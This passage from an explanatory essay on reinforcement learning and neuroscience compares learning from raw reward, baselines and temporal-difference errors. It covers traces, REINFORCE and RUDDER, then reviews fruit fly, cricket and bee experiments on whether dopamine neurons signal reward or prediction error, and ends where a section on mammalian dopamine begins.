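Because REINFORCE sums the rewards first, it isn't direct reinforcement in the strict sense. An eligibility trace gets round this. The learner keeps a trace, z, and at each step does two things:

new z = βz + (a − p)

change in w = α × r × z

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. Suppose β is 0.9 and the learner waits in S when p is 0.5. The trace becomes 0.5, the reward is 0 and w stays the same. In T there is only one action, whose probability is always 1, so it adds nothing to the trace, which fades to 0.45. The reward of 3 then changes w by α × 3 × 0.45 = 1.35α, exactly as much as the whole return did.

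The two always agree in this way if w stays fixed during the episode. Each reward is applied to every earlier action, multiplied by β for each step in between. So if we group the terms by action, each action is multiplied by the sum of the rewards from then on, discounted by β.

In this rule, the reinforcement signal at every step is the external reward, whatever the learner expected. The general form is change in w = α × x × reinforcement signal, and here the trace replaces the cue x. The trace records what the learner did and contains no prediction of reward. The rule is direct reinforcement in the strict sense, and a learner that uses it learns to wait.

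A learner can also use traces to learn values. Suppose Q(wait) fades by αQ(wait) each time the learner waits, and each later reward r adds α × r × trace. The trace starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. Over one episode, Q(wait) changes by α(2.7 − Q(wait)) in total, which is the Monte Carlo rule. So even if Lochner and colleagues meant only that a learner cannot learn values from raw reward, their claim is too strong, because a learner with traces and fading can. However, this method needs a separate weight for every situation. If several cues were present at once, each would have its own error, and they wouldn't compete as cues do in animals.

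Baxter and Bartlett studied the trace rule for policies in tasks that never end, where the aim is to maximise the average reward per step. Their learner needs no knowledge of the underlying state and stores only two numbers for each weight. What it learns can depend heavily on β, the fraction of the trace kept from one step to the next. In a simplified version of the can-collecting task, the robot always searches when its battery is high and chooses between waiting and recharging when it is low. Always waiting brings in 1 can per step, while always recharging brings in an average of 1.33, because the robot then spends two thirds of its time searching. If β is above two thirds, the average update makes recharging more likely. If β is below two thirds, the update makes waiting more likely, because too little of the trace is left when the extra cans arrive.

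A short trace therefore gives a biased estimate of the gradient. Baxter and Bartlett proved that the bias disappears as β approaches 1, and that it is small once 1/(1 − β) is well above the time it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process. But the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − β), because a trace long enough to include all of an action's consequences also includes a lot of unrelated reward.

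They proved that the estimate converges when the policy stays fixed while the learner gathers data. A learner that changes its policy at every step is harder to analyse. The only convergence proof they knew of for that case, by Peter Marbach and John Tsitsiklis, covers a rule that subtracts a running estimate of the average reward. The theory of raw reward with traces was therefore less complete than the theory of the version that subtracts the average. Still, Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, used the estimates to improve policies on a toy problem and several more realistic ones.

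### What subtracting a baseline changes

Many policy learners subtract a baseline, b, from the return:

change in w = α(G − b)(a − p)

Subtracting the baseline b adds −αb(a − p) to each update of the raw rule. The learner waits with probability p, so the average of a is p and the average of a − p is 0. The baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

The proof for any number of actions is nearly as short. The average of the added term is −αb times

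Σ P(a) × [(rate of change of P(a))/P(a)] = Σ rate of change of P(a)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0.

The baseline b can be any number, and it can depend on the state or on past rewards, but not on the action the learner has just chosen. If b were the return the learner had just received, for instance, every update would be zero.

The baseline does change the noise. Suppose two equally likely actions give returns of 101 and 100. With a sigmoid policy and no baseline, the update is α × 101 × 0.5 = 50.5α after the better action and α × 100 × (−0.5) = −50α after the worse one. The average is 0.25α, but the standard deviation is 50.25α. The learner would have to average about 40,000 updates to bring the noise down to the size of that 0.25α. With a baseline of 100.5, the update is α × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25α after the better action and α × (−0.5) × (−0.5)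 = 0.25α after the worse one, so every update moves the policy toward the better action.

A poor baseline adds noise. A baseline of 1,000 would give the same average with a standard deviation of about 450α. Williams mentions that using the average reward as the baseline doesn't quite minimise the noise, but in simulations by Peter Dayan, learners using the best baseline learned only slightly faster.

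A baseline also makes a learner less likely to get stuck on the worse action, as it did for Cross's rule. If each action has a fixed reward, any baseline between the two rewards makes every update shift the learner towards the better action.

In the take-or-wait task, the average return is 1.85 when p is 0.5, and the average immediate reward is 0.5. The table gives the change in w as a multiple of α:

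| Reinforcement signal | After waiting | After taking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Immediate reward − 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Return | +1.35 | −0.5 | +0.425 |
| Return − 1.85 | +0.425 | +0.425 | +0.425 |

Changing from immediate reward to return reverses the direction of learning. Subtracting the average makes the updates steadier but does not change their direction, so a learner that uses an immediate-reward error will drift more reliably towards taking than one that uses the raw reward.

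The natural baseline for a state is its predicted value, V(s). The signal is then the prediction error G − V(s), where G is the return, and the learner learns both values and a policy. Sutton and Barto's textbook still doesn't class this learner as an actor–critic. Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for values that the learner uses to bootstrap, since only bootstrapping introduces bias, in a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*. An error in the baseline V(s) leaves more noise in the updates but doesn't change their average, whereas an error in V(s′) can push the policy the wrong way if the learner replaces the return with r + γV(s′).

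### Why the proof stops at policies

The proof depends on the factor a − p, which averages zero. The conditioning rule instead multiplies the signal by x, which is 1 whenever the cue is present, so subtracting a baseline there does change the average update.

After ten pairings with food, the tone in the conditioning example had a strength of 2 under direct reinforcement and 0.89 under the error rule. Subtracting a constant 0.5 from each reward instead would give a strength of 1, and subtracting 1 would leave it at 0. So the associative strength an animal learns depends on what is subtracted from the reward.

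The same problem affects a learner that keeps a separate strength for each action and adds αG to the one it just used. At a learning rate of 0.5, ten takes give "take" a strength of 5, while three waits give "wait" only 4.05. The learner prefers taking because it has taken more often. REINFORCE corrects for this. If the learner waits only 10% of the time, each take lowers w by just 0.1α, and each wait raises it by 2.7 × 0.9 = 2.43α. The average change in w is 0.1 × 2.43α − 0.9 × 0.1α, or about +0.15α, which still favours waiting.

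The failure of direct reinforcement in conditioning is therefore weak evidence about whether it can train a policy. An animal could learn its predictions from errors and still learn some of its actions from raw reward.

### Early experiments with a critic

The proofs don't measure how much prediction errors help in practice. In *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) trained a program to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The program got a reward of −1 when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track, and 0 otherwise. Its associative search element chose the pushes. Its adaptive critic element learned to predict failure and gave the search element feedback while the pole was still up.

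BOXES, by Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers, was an older program for the same task. According to Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal, in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, BOXES kept the pole up for 72,000 time steps after 600 trials, while the 1983 program reached more than 60,000 within 100 trials. This suggests that the newer program learned faster, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the critic, because BOXES also chose its actions differently, always picking the push with the longest average time until failure.

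A few years later, Rosen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the search element with and without the critic. Each version had ten runs of 100 trials. By the end, the search element kept the pole up for an average of 1,578 steps alone and 131,297 steps with the critic, about 83 times as long.

The difference is huge, but it isn't a fair measure of what raw reward can do. The search element did have an eligibility trace, so it could link a failure to earlier pushes. However, the trace recorded each push as +1 or −1 without subtracting its probability, so the recorded values generally didn't average zero, and Williams's proof doesn't cover this case. The search element also learned only from failures. If the pole stayed up for 100,000 steps, it learned nothing until the eventual failure, which then counted most heavily against the last few pushes.

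Another of their experiments suggests that this lack of feedback was a large part of the problem. They removed the critic and gave the search element an extra reward whenever the cart and pole returned to an earlier state, with larger rewards for quicker returns. This version averaged more than 400,000 steps after 100 trials, three times as long as the version with the critic, even though it predicted nothing. The extra reward was a guess that suited this task, where staying in a stable cycle means the pole doesn't fall, but it would be useless or harmful in many others. A critic needs no such guess because it learns what to reward from experience. Rosen and colleagues didn't tune any of the programs, so the exact ratios mean little.

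Sutton's 1984 thesis tested the baseline more directly by comparing several rules for a single unit with two possible outputs. Williams reports that the rule that subtracted a running average of past rewards, which Sutton called reinforcement comparison, outperformed all the others, including the raw-reward rule that matches Cross's when rewards are 0 or 1. This is good evidence that a baseline speeds up learning, but it doesn't show whether a baseline helps with long-term reward, because every reward in these tasks was immediate.

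Williams found that REINFORCE was "generally very slow even when it succeeds", and that the episodic version was especially slow. He attributed this to it spreading credit evenly over everything the learner did in the episode. If a learner makes 100 choices and only one matters, the other 99 get the same credit for a good return, and the effects of that undeserved credit take many episodes to cancel out.

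### Alternatives to the TD error

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes evolution strategies, which don't keep track of individual actions. The learner nudges its weights at random, runs whole episodes with the altered policy, and moves the weights towards the nudges that brought higher returns. In the take-or-wait task, nudging w from 0 to 1 raises the chance of waiting to 0.73 and the average return to 2.24. Nudging it to −1 lowers them to 0.27 and 1.46, so the learner increases w. The method needs no prediction, and a baseline leaves its average update unchanged because the nudges average zero. But the learner has to use a single number, the return, to adjust every weight at once.

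RUDDER instead adds a prediction to deal with long delays. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) explains that RUDDER trains a network to predict an episode's return, then divides the predicted return among the steps according to how much each contributed. If a learner in the take-or-wait task chooses each action half the time and rewards are not discounted, the expected return is 2 before it chooses, 3 after it waits and 1 after it takes. Waiting therefore raises the prediction by 1 and taking lowers it by 1, so the learner gets feedback as soon as it chooses.

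*RUDDER* (2018) compares the number of episodes that different methods needed to learn an artificial task, averaged over 100 runs:

| Method | Reward delay of 10 | Reward delay of 20 | Reward delay of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,814 | 3,850 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 22,911 | 50,464 |
| Q-learning | 66,141 | 171,572 | 383,422 |

RUDDER hardly slows down as the delay grows, which supports the idea that predictions help with assigning credit. But Monte Carlo learning, which doesn't bootstrap, was six to eight times as fast as Q-learning, which learns from the TD error and was the slowest of the three. This is probably because Q-learning passes a delayed reward back one step at a time. The task was built to have long delays, so these numbers don't carry over to tasks with frequent rewards.

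*GTRL* (2026) points out that each one-step update also inherits the error of the one before. Park (2025), in *RL without TD learning*, proposes a divide-and-conquer method instead. Suppose the learner gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, so that the value of a state is γ raised to the number of steps remaining. If it takes four steps to reach a halfway point and four more to reach the goal, each half has a value of γ⁴, and their product, γ⁸, is the value of the whole route. By joining segments in pairs, the learner can cover 1,024 steps in ten rounds.

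This removes the TD error but keeps bootstrapping, because the learner still builds long-range predictions from its own shorter-range ones. Later methods also bring back some step-by-step learning. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) combines divide-and-conquer with an update that carries value back several steps at a time, and the combination did best in three long tasks when that update covered 25 steps or more. *GTRL* adds TD learning itself. This work is therefore evidence that one-step TD errors work poorly on very long tasks, but it provides little evidence either way about raw reward.

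### Which version of the claim holds

Lochner and colleagues' claim is true of a learner that has no trace and changes each action using only the reward that comes with it. Barto (1995) makes the same point but includes the condition. He writes in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that if immediate reward alone reinforces actions, learning depends only on their short-term consequences.

The claim is false for a learner that uses whole returns, or raw rewards with a long enough trace, because such a learner improves its long-term reward on average without a critic, a baseline or any prediction. Prediction errors are therefore one solution to delayed reward, and their advantage is mostly efficiency.

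One benefit of learning from a TD target instead of the full return is lower noise. If every reward includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and γ is 0.99, the discounted return over a very long run has a standard deviation of about 7. The TD target, r + γV(s′), contains the noise of only one reward once V has settled, so its standard deviation is about 1. However, any errors in V carry over into the target.

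A TD learner can also learn before an episode ends, as in Sutton's weather example, while a learner with traces has to wait at least until a reward arrives. The pole-balancing experiments suggest that this difference matters more the longer an episode lasts.

A task that never ends has no complete return, so plain Monte Carlo learning and episodic REINFORCE apply only if the learner cuts its experience into pieces. The trace rule does apply, but shortening the trace adds bias and lengthening it adds noise. With a TD error, the learner can take account of distant rewards without a long trace.

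An insect whose dopamine neurons signalled only external reward could therefore still learn to act for the long term, if those neurons trained its tendencies to act and the trace of each action lasted until its rewards arrived.

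## Do insects learn from the reward itself or from an error?

Whether a real insect could learn this way depends on which synapses its dopamine neurons change and what makes those neurons fire. Most of the evidence comes from the fruit fly.

### The mushroom body circuit

When a fly smells an odour, about 5–10% of the Kenyon cells in its mushroom body become active. Each odour activates a different set of cells, so the set serves as the cue. The Kenyon cells excite a much smaller group of output neurons, some of which make the fly approach the odour while others make it avoid it. The fly's behaviour depends on the difference in activity between these two types of output neuron.

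Bennett and colleagues describe two clusters of dopamine neurons that reach the synapses between the Kenyon cells and the output neurons. Most neurons in the PAM cluster respond to rewards such as sugar, while those in the PPL1 cluster respond to punishments such as electric shock. If dopamine arrives while a Kenyon cell is active, the cell's synapse usually weakens. Dopamine released in response to reward weakens synapses onto avoidance neurons, and dopamine released in response to punishment weakens synapses onto approach neurons. A fly therefore learns to approach an odour by losing its tendency to avoid it.

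In the standard model, the dopamine neurons signal the reward itself:

change in avoidance strength = −α × x × r

The strength of these synapses can't go below zero, so learning stops there. This limits how strong a cue can become, so after enough training, the fly is as drawn to an odour that brings a small reward as to one that brings a large reward.

This is direct reinforcement with the sign reversed. The proof that raw reward can train a policy doesn't apply to it, because x records only that the odour was present, not which action the fly took.

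### Four families of learning rule

The standard model is one of many. Webb sorts 25 years of mushroom-body models into four families, according to what has to happen for a synapse to change:

| Family | When the synapse changes | How reward takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | The Kenyon cell and the output neuron are active together | Not at all, or by making the output neuron fire |
| Kandelian | The Kenyon cell is active around the time dopamine arrives | Through the dopamine |
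| Three-factor | The Kenyon cell and the output neuron are both active, and dopamine arrives | Through the dopamine, which permits or directs the change |
| Prediction error | As in the Kandelian family | Through the dopamine, which feedback from the output neurons adjusts |

Hebbian rules are named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, and Kandelian rules after Eric Kandel, who studied learning in sea slugs. The standard model is Kandelian. Webb notes that many papers call Kandelian rules Hebbian, which obscures the fact that these rules don't depend on the output neuron's activity.

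The first model to draw on recordings related to the mushroom body, a simulated foraging bee, already used prediction errors. It was based on a bee neuron that responds strongly to sugar water and, after training, also responds more to an odour that precedes the sugar. If the neuron signals prediction errors, it should also respond less to sugar the bee expects. Webb found that this smaller response seems to have been hypothesised rather than measured.

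### How feedback could turn dopamine into an error

Some output neurons send signals back to the dopamine neurons. In Bennett and colleagues' model, the avoidance neurons excite the reward dopamine neurons, so the dopamine signal depends on what the fly has already learned.

Suppose the avoidance output starts at 1 and a reward of 0.4 follows the odour. The reward dopamine neurons receive 0.4 from the reward and 1 from the avoidance neurons, so they fire at 1.4. (We leave out their constant input from the Kenyon cells.) The extra firing weakens the avoidance synapses, which reduces the feedback. Once the avoidance output has fallen to 0.6, the dopamine neurons fire at 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same rate as for an unrewarded odour before training. The approach output is still 1, so the difference between the two outputs is 0.4, which correctly predicts the reward.

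If the fly then smells the odour and gets nothing, the dopamine neurons fire at only 0.6. For the avoidance synapses to recover, something has to strengthen them when dopamine is low. Bennett and colleagues add a constant strengthening for this purpose, which gives:

change in avoidance strength = α × x × (1 − dopamine firing)

Without this constant, the synapses in their model could only weaken. Eventually every odour would drive both outputs to zero, and the fly would choose at random.

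Even with the constant, this "valence-specific" circuit can predict rewards only up to a limit. Rewards of 1.5 and 2 both drive the avoidance output to 0, so the circuit predicts 1 in both cases and the fly can't tell which odour is better. The model also predicts that the dopamine neurons will keep firing above their resting rate however often the fly gets either reward, which experimenters can test.

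Bennett and colleagues remove the limit in a "mixed-valence" circuit, where rewards also inhibit the punishment dopamine neurons and punishments inhibit the reward ones. Each output neuron also inhibits the dopamine neurons of its own kind through an intermediate cell. Each dopamine neuron can then signal the whole error by firing above or below its resting rate. However, synapses in this circuit have to respond to dopamine from both kinds of neuron, whereas most experiments have found that each kind acts only on output neurons of the opposite kind.

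Bennett and colleagues compared the two circuits with 439 published fly experiments, including controls, and the circuits did about equally well. Their correlations with the effects of switching neurons on or off were 0.68 and 0.65. Both circuits compute errors, so the comparison doesn't show whether a raw-reward model would have done worse.

For a single odour, direct reinforcement with decay would give the same result as the first circuit if the avoidance synapse drifted back towards its resting strength of 1 whenever the odour was present. Bennett and colleagues mention forgetting as an alternative to feedback but leave the comparison for later work.

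*Prediction error drives associative learning and conditioned behavior* (Jürgensen, Sakagiannis and colleagues, 2024) models the fruit fly larva in more detail, with 72 Kenyon cells, two output neurons and two dopamine neurons that fire individual spikes. With feedback, the simulated larva's preference for a rewarded odour levelled off, and it settled higher when the reward was stronger. Without feedback, the preference rose sharply until the avoidance neuron stopped firing.

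This model also needs a way to strengthen synapses again. Each spike of an output neuron moves its synapses part of the way back to their starting strength. When the reward stops, this recovery gradually removes the preference, so extinction works more like fading than learning from a negative error. *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* (2021) also derives its errors from output neurons that excite dopamine neurons. But as Webb describes it, extinction in that model leaves the first memory in place and adds a second, opposing one.

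Jürgensen and colleagues show that feedback can produce a realistic learning curve, but not that flies need the feedback. A stronger recovery might also keep the avoidance neuron from falling silent.

Their model includes an eligibility trace, whose timing matters for long-term reward. Learning was strongest when the reward began 10 to 30 seconds after the odour and disappeared at long delays. Jürgensen and colleagues say this matches experiments on larvae, although the real trace seems to last slightly longer. If other insects' traces are equally short, a bee that relied on them alone could hardly connect a turn early in a foraging trip with food found several minutes later.

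### Blocking in bees, flies and crickets

The feedback carries the combined output for all the odours present, so the odours share one error and the circuit should produce blocking. Early experiments found blocking in honeybees, but later ones with more careful controls did not clearly reproduce it. Experiments with pairs of odours in fruit flies also failed to find it. These results led many researchers to doubt that insects learn from errors.

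Bennett and colleagues' simulations show how a fly that learns from a shared error can still fail to show blocking. Suppose odour X activates ten Kenyon cells, and each contributes 0.1 to a predicted reward of 1. If mixing X with a new odour Y silences five of those cells, the prediction for the mixture is only 0.5. Half of the reward is then unexpected, so the fly learns about Y. Soto made much the same argument about failures to find blocking in rodents.

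Mixing could also produce what looks like blocking even if the first stage of training had made no difference. If mixing changes which cells respond to Y, the fly may learn about the mixture but still respond little to Y alone, because Y alone activates different cells. To rule this out, an experiment needs a control group that also trains on the mixture.

Combining an odour with something the insect sees should reduce the problem. Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015) did this with crickets in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, using water as the reward. The crickets first had four pairings of a visual pattern with water, then four in which water followed the pattern and an odour together. Their preference for the odour did not rise significantly. It did rise in control crickets that had received the pattern and the water separately in the first stage,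 and the two groups differed clearly. This blocking also occurred when the odour was trained first and the pattern was added later.

Terao and colleagues also tested whether loss of attention could explain the result. In the theories of Mackintosh and of Pearce and Hall, an animal stops attending to the new cue only after at least one trial with both cues, so it should learn about that cue normally on the first trial. But the crickets still showed blocking after only one such trial. Crickets trained on the pattern also responded to the odour with their mouthparts about as often as the controls did, so they had evidently noticed it.

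A second experiment removed competition between cues. In crickets, reward learning depends on octopamine, a chemical relative of dopamine, while dopamine serves learning about punishment. Terao and colleagues gave crickets a drug that blocks octopamine receptors, then paired an odour with water four times. Their model predicts that the drugged crickets learn to expect water after the odour but don't learn to approach the odour. The next day, the crickets received one more pairing without the drug. A fully expected reward produces no error, so they shouldn't have learned from this pairing, and the results matched that prediction. Control crickets that had received the odour and water separately under the drug did learn from a single pairing.

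Terao and colleagues call this effect "auto-blocking" and say that no rival theory explains it, which seems a little too strong. In the Pearce–Hall theory, a learner attends less to a cue once its outcome is predictable, even if no other cue is present, so a cricket that had come to expect water might learn slowly the next day. But that theory does not easily explain the one-trial blocking result. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that crickets learn from prediction errors, though they don't show which neurons compute the errors.

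*Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* (Sen, El-Keredy and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence from conditioned inhibition. The researchers gave fly larvae sugar and an odour at separate times. The larvae's preference for the odour fell below baseline, which the researchers measured by testing trained larvae with sugar present so that they wouldn't search for it. Raw reward can't explain this, because the odour and the sugar never occurred together. A shared error can, if the larvae had come to expect sugar from their surroundings and the odour then signalled its absence.

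### Bypassing the fly's expectations

Terao and colleagues interfered with the chemical signal for reward. Rajagopalan and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding flies, one that acts upstream of the dopamine neurons and one that activates them directly.

A single fly starts each trial in the clean-air arm of a Y-shaped arena. Each of the other two arms contains a different odour. The fly can enter an arm and turn back, which counts as rejecting the odour, or walk to the end, which counts as choosing it. A half-second pulse of red light then rewards some choices by activating neurons that normally detect sugar. Because the fly eats no sugar, it doesn't get full and can make hundreds of choices.

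In the main task, each odour had a set probability of gaining a reward on each trial, and the reward stayed available until the fly chose that odour. The probabilities changed every 80 trials. All 18 flies roughly followed the matching law, with slight undermatching. They took 15 to 20 trials to adjust to each change, and their choices depended on many earlier rewards, so they weren't simply staying after a reward and switching after a miss. A separate test confirmed that the learning relied on the mushroom body. Six flies whose Kenyon cells lacked a dopamine receptor showed no detectable learning, unlike seven controls.

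Rajagopalan and colleagues then simulated the mushroom body with different learning rules. As Loewenstein and Seung's theorem would suggest, the simulated flies matched if the rule subtracted an average from either the reward or the Kenyon cells' activity. With neither subtraction, each reward weakened the synapses for the odour present and nothing strengthened them again, so the simulated flies came to accept both odours and chose them about equally often.

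When the researchers fitted these rules to the real flies' choices, subtracting the expected reward improved the fit on average, but the rule without any expectation fitted some flies better. These flies also tended to match less closely, as the theory predicts. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that undermatching might arise because only some parts of the mushroom body use expectations. Another possibility is that flies average rewards over too long a period to keep up with the changes.

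The fits alone couldn't establish where the subtraction happens, so Rajagopalan and colleagues used flies in which the light activated PAM dopamine neurons instead of sugar-sensing ones. If these neurons normally signal reward minus expected reward, activating them directly should replace that error with a signal that is the same every time, and the flies should behave as if they had no expectation.

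In the 100:0 task, one odour is always rewarded and the other never is. Under the model without expectation, the fly comes to accept the rewarded odour whenever it meets it, but its response to the other odour never changes. Suppose the fly initially accepts each odour half the time, and always goes to the other arm after rejecting one. Once it has learned, it meets the rewarded odour first on half of the trials and accepts it. On the other half it meets the unrewarded odour first, rejects it half the time and then chooses the rewarded one. It therefore chooses the rewarded odour on 50% + 25% = 75% of trials, which is about where the full simulation levelled off.

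In the 80:20 task, rewards become available with a probability of 80% for one odour and 20% for the other. Both odours bring some reward, so the simulated fly eventually accepts both. It then takes whichever it meets first, so it chooses the better odour only 50% of the time.

Flies rewarded through their sugar-sensing neurons learned to prefer the better odour in both tasks. With direct dopamine stimulation, the flies' choices levelled off near the predicted 75% and 50%. Eight of these flies did each task, and they significantly preferred the better odour in the 100:0 task but not in the 80:20 task. In the longer task with changing probabilities, 26 flies with dopamine stimulation matched much less than the sugar group, and the rule without expectation now fit better on average.

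In a circular arena with a similar light intensity, the two methods produced similar learning. This suggests that the difference in the Y-shaped arena did not arise because light activates neurons deep in the brain less effectively than sugar-sensing neurons near the surface. Rajagopalan and colleagues instead propose that the arenas differ because a fly that has accepted the rewarded odour can stay in it in the circular arena, whereas the Y-shaped arena keeps presenting the fly with the unrewarded one.

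This experiment also helps show whether flies learn from raw reward or from an error, which conditioning with a single cue could not settle. If a fly learned from raw reward and its synapses faded whenever the odour was present, stimulating the dopamine neurons directly would not stop the fading, and the fly should still behave normally. The loss of matching suggests that expected reward is subtracted in the dopamine neurons or before them. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the samples were small and the light activated many PAM neurons together, which natural sugar may not do.

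In Rajagopalan and colleagues' model, the expected reward is a running average of recent rewards. A fly could keep one average for everything it does, which would be a baseline in the sense used for policies, or a separate prediction for each odour. Matching doesn't distinguish between the two, and it doesn't show that the fly takes later rewards into account.

### What the dopamine neurons signal

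Recording from the neurons is a more direct test. If they signal errors, their response to a reward or punishment should shrink as the fly learns to expect it. According to Bennett and colleagues, Dylla and colleagues saw responses shrink as an odour was repeatedly paired with a reinforcer. But the responses shrank about as much when 90 seconds separated the two, so Dylla and colleagues concluded that the neurons were not signalling prediction errors. Bennett and colleagues think the evidence was insufficient to decide either way.

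Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest a reason for such mixed results. If expectation reaches the dopamine neurons through the output neurons, it will do so only while the fly can smell the odour. Experiments in which the odour and the reinforcer overlapped found signs of expectation, while one that separated them did not.

There is better evidence that flies use dopamine when an expected outcome fails to arrive. Felsenberg and colleagues trained flies to expect a reward after an odour, then presented the odour alone. This normally weakens the flies' preference for the odour, but blocking the output of the dopamine neurons that signal punishment during this stage kept the preference from weakening. If dopamine signalled only rewards and punishments that occurred, these neurons would have had nothing to signal. The result fits a prediction error split between two groups of dopamine neurons, with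 the punishment group signalling outcomes that are worse than expected.

*Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* (2024) reports recordings of electrical activity in more than 500 flies. PPL1 neurons raised or lowered their firing depending on the innate and learned value of punishments, rewards and odours, so they clearly signal more than punishment alone. But a response to an odour's learned value isn't necessarily a prediction error. To compute an error, the fly must also subtract that value from the reward or punishment it receives.

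Choi, Srinivasan and Grover published the most complete set of error-like responses in 2026, in *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons*. They trained flies to associate a cue with a punishment while recording calcium activity, a sign of firing, from dopamine neurons in the PPM3 cluster. As the flies learned, the response moved from the punishment to the cue. It dropped when an expected punishment didn't come and rose when a punishment was stronger than expected.

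The same neurons also showed slower changes that tracked learning over many trials. Inserting a gap between cue and punishment delayed both kinds of signal, and the flies took correspondingly longer to learn. During the gap, activity built up around the time the punishment was due.

These results show that a fly's brain can produce prediction errors, but they don't show whether reward learning in the mushroom body uses them. The task used only punishment, and PPM3 neurons mainly supply the central complex, a region involved in navigation and movement, whereas the dopamine neurons in the mushroom-body models belong to the PAM and PPL1 clusters.

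Even within the mushroom body, dopamine neurons may not all signal the same thing. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, note that movement, novelty and internal state also affect their activity. They trained a simulated network on several learning tasks without specifying what its dopamine neurons should signal. The neurons developed varied responses, although Webb notes that as a group they could be read as encoding prediction errors. Extinction and second-order conditioning required feedback within the network, but simple conditioning didn't.

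Webb warns that looking for prediction errors could lead researchers to overlook other uses of the feedback. She describes a model of six dopamine neurons and six output neurons, built from well-studied fly circuits, that lacks the direct negative feedback needed to compute an error. Its positive feedback loops help stabilise learning and transfer memories between parts of the mushroom body. So we can't conclude from the wiring alone that the circuit computes an error.

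### Could the mushroom body compute a TD error?

Lochner and colleagues propose extending Bennett and colleagues' circuit from immediate-reward errors to the TD error that SARSA uses. In their model, the output neurons represent Q, the long-term value of an action, and send feedback to the dopamine neurons along a fast pathway and a slow one. When the fly moves to a new state, the fast pathway already carries the new prediction while the slow pathway still carries the old one.

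If we ignore punishments, the approach neurons excite the reward dopamine neurons through the fast pathway and the punishment dopamine neurons through the slow one. Suppose a fly predicts a value of 2 in one place, then moves to another where it predicts 3, and finds no food on the way. The reward dopamine neurons receive 0 + 3 and the punishment dopamine neurons receive 2. The difference is 1, which is the TD error when γ is 1. A slightly weaker fast pathway would give a γ below 1.

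Besides the two pathways, the circuit needs a way to send the dopamine neurons only the value of the action the fly chose. Lochner and colleagues suggest that the output neurons inhibit each other until only one remains active. The error should change only the synapses for that action, so they propose a three-factor rule, in which a synapse changes only if its output neuron was also active.

That last requirement is a weak point. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that, in flies, an output neuron's activity does not affect how its synapses change, as do Rajagopalan and colleagues. The evidence for three-factor rules in the mushroom body comes from locusts, where the relative timing of spikes matters. Lochner and colleagues allow that the fly might select its action elsewhere, for example in the central complex, with feedback taking a longer route.

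The anatomical evidence for the proposal comes mostly from fly larvae. Eschbach and colleagues found that some larval dopamine neurons get more than half of their input from direct or indirect feedback from output neurons. The feedback pathways include excitatory and inhibitory connections, and activating some of the feedback neurons can drive learning. Lochner and colleagues treat these pathways as candidates for the fast and slow pathways, but it isn't known whether they converge as a TD error requires.

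Behavioural experiments give only indirect support for TD learning in insects. Adult flies and honeybees show second-order conditioning, which a TD error or other mechanisms can explain. Sen and colleagues found no evidence of it in larvae, the animals with the best-mapped feedback, but their larvae smelled the trained odour and the new one together. As with the light and the tone, a TD learner would come to respond to the new odour only if it came before the trained one, so the result is weaker evidence against TD learning than it seems.

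Some of the recordings also suggest a TD error. TD learning predicts that the response will move from the outcome to the cue, as it does in the PPM3 neurons. Dylla and colleagues found that mushroom-body dopamine neurons responded more to an odour after training. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their models predict a smaller response and that the increase is consistent with TD learning.

An insect might also manage some long-term tasks without a TD error. Lochner and colleagues discuss a model by Antoine Wystrach in which an insect learns to find its nest by sight. The central complex tracks the direction home and signals to the mushroom body whether the nest lies to the left or the right. This signal trains the insect to associate each view with a turn, with no prediction subtracted. The insect doesn't have to reach the nest before it can learn from a turn, because the central complex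 already tracks the way home. Lochner and colleagues point out that a TD error would be harmful here, because the signal is larger the further the insect faces away from home, so an insect that maximised the total signal would learn to face the wrong way.

Lochner and colleagues propose testing whether insects use TD errors by putting a tethered insect on a treadmill in a virtual world. Its walking would change the colours around it according to fixed rules, and it would get rewards only in certain places. If its dopamine neurons signal TD errors, they should become more active as it nears a reward, even in places where it has never received one. The researchers could then disrupt the feedback from output neurons to see whether the insect still learned its way to the reward.

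## Does mammalian dopamine carry reward or error?

Researchers have recorded from the dopamine neurons of monkeys, rats and mice for decades, so there is far more evidence about mammals than about insects. Most of these neurons lie in two midbrain areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Many send their axons to the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions.

Suppose a light comes on one step before a drop of juice worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the animal has learned to expect the juice but cannot tell when the light will come on. Each hypothesis then predicts a different set of signals:

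| What dopamine carries | Unexpected juice | Expected juice | Juice omitted | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate-reward error | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| TD error | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |

A negative error would lower a neuron's firing below its resting rate. The neuron's responses to expected and omitted juice can show whether it signals reward or error, but only its response to the light can show which of the two kinds of error it signals.

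### Four responses in monkeys

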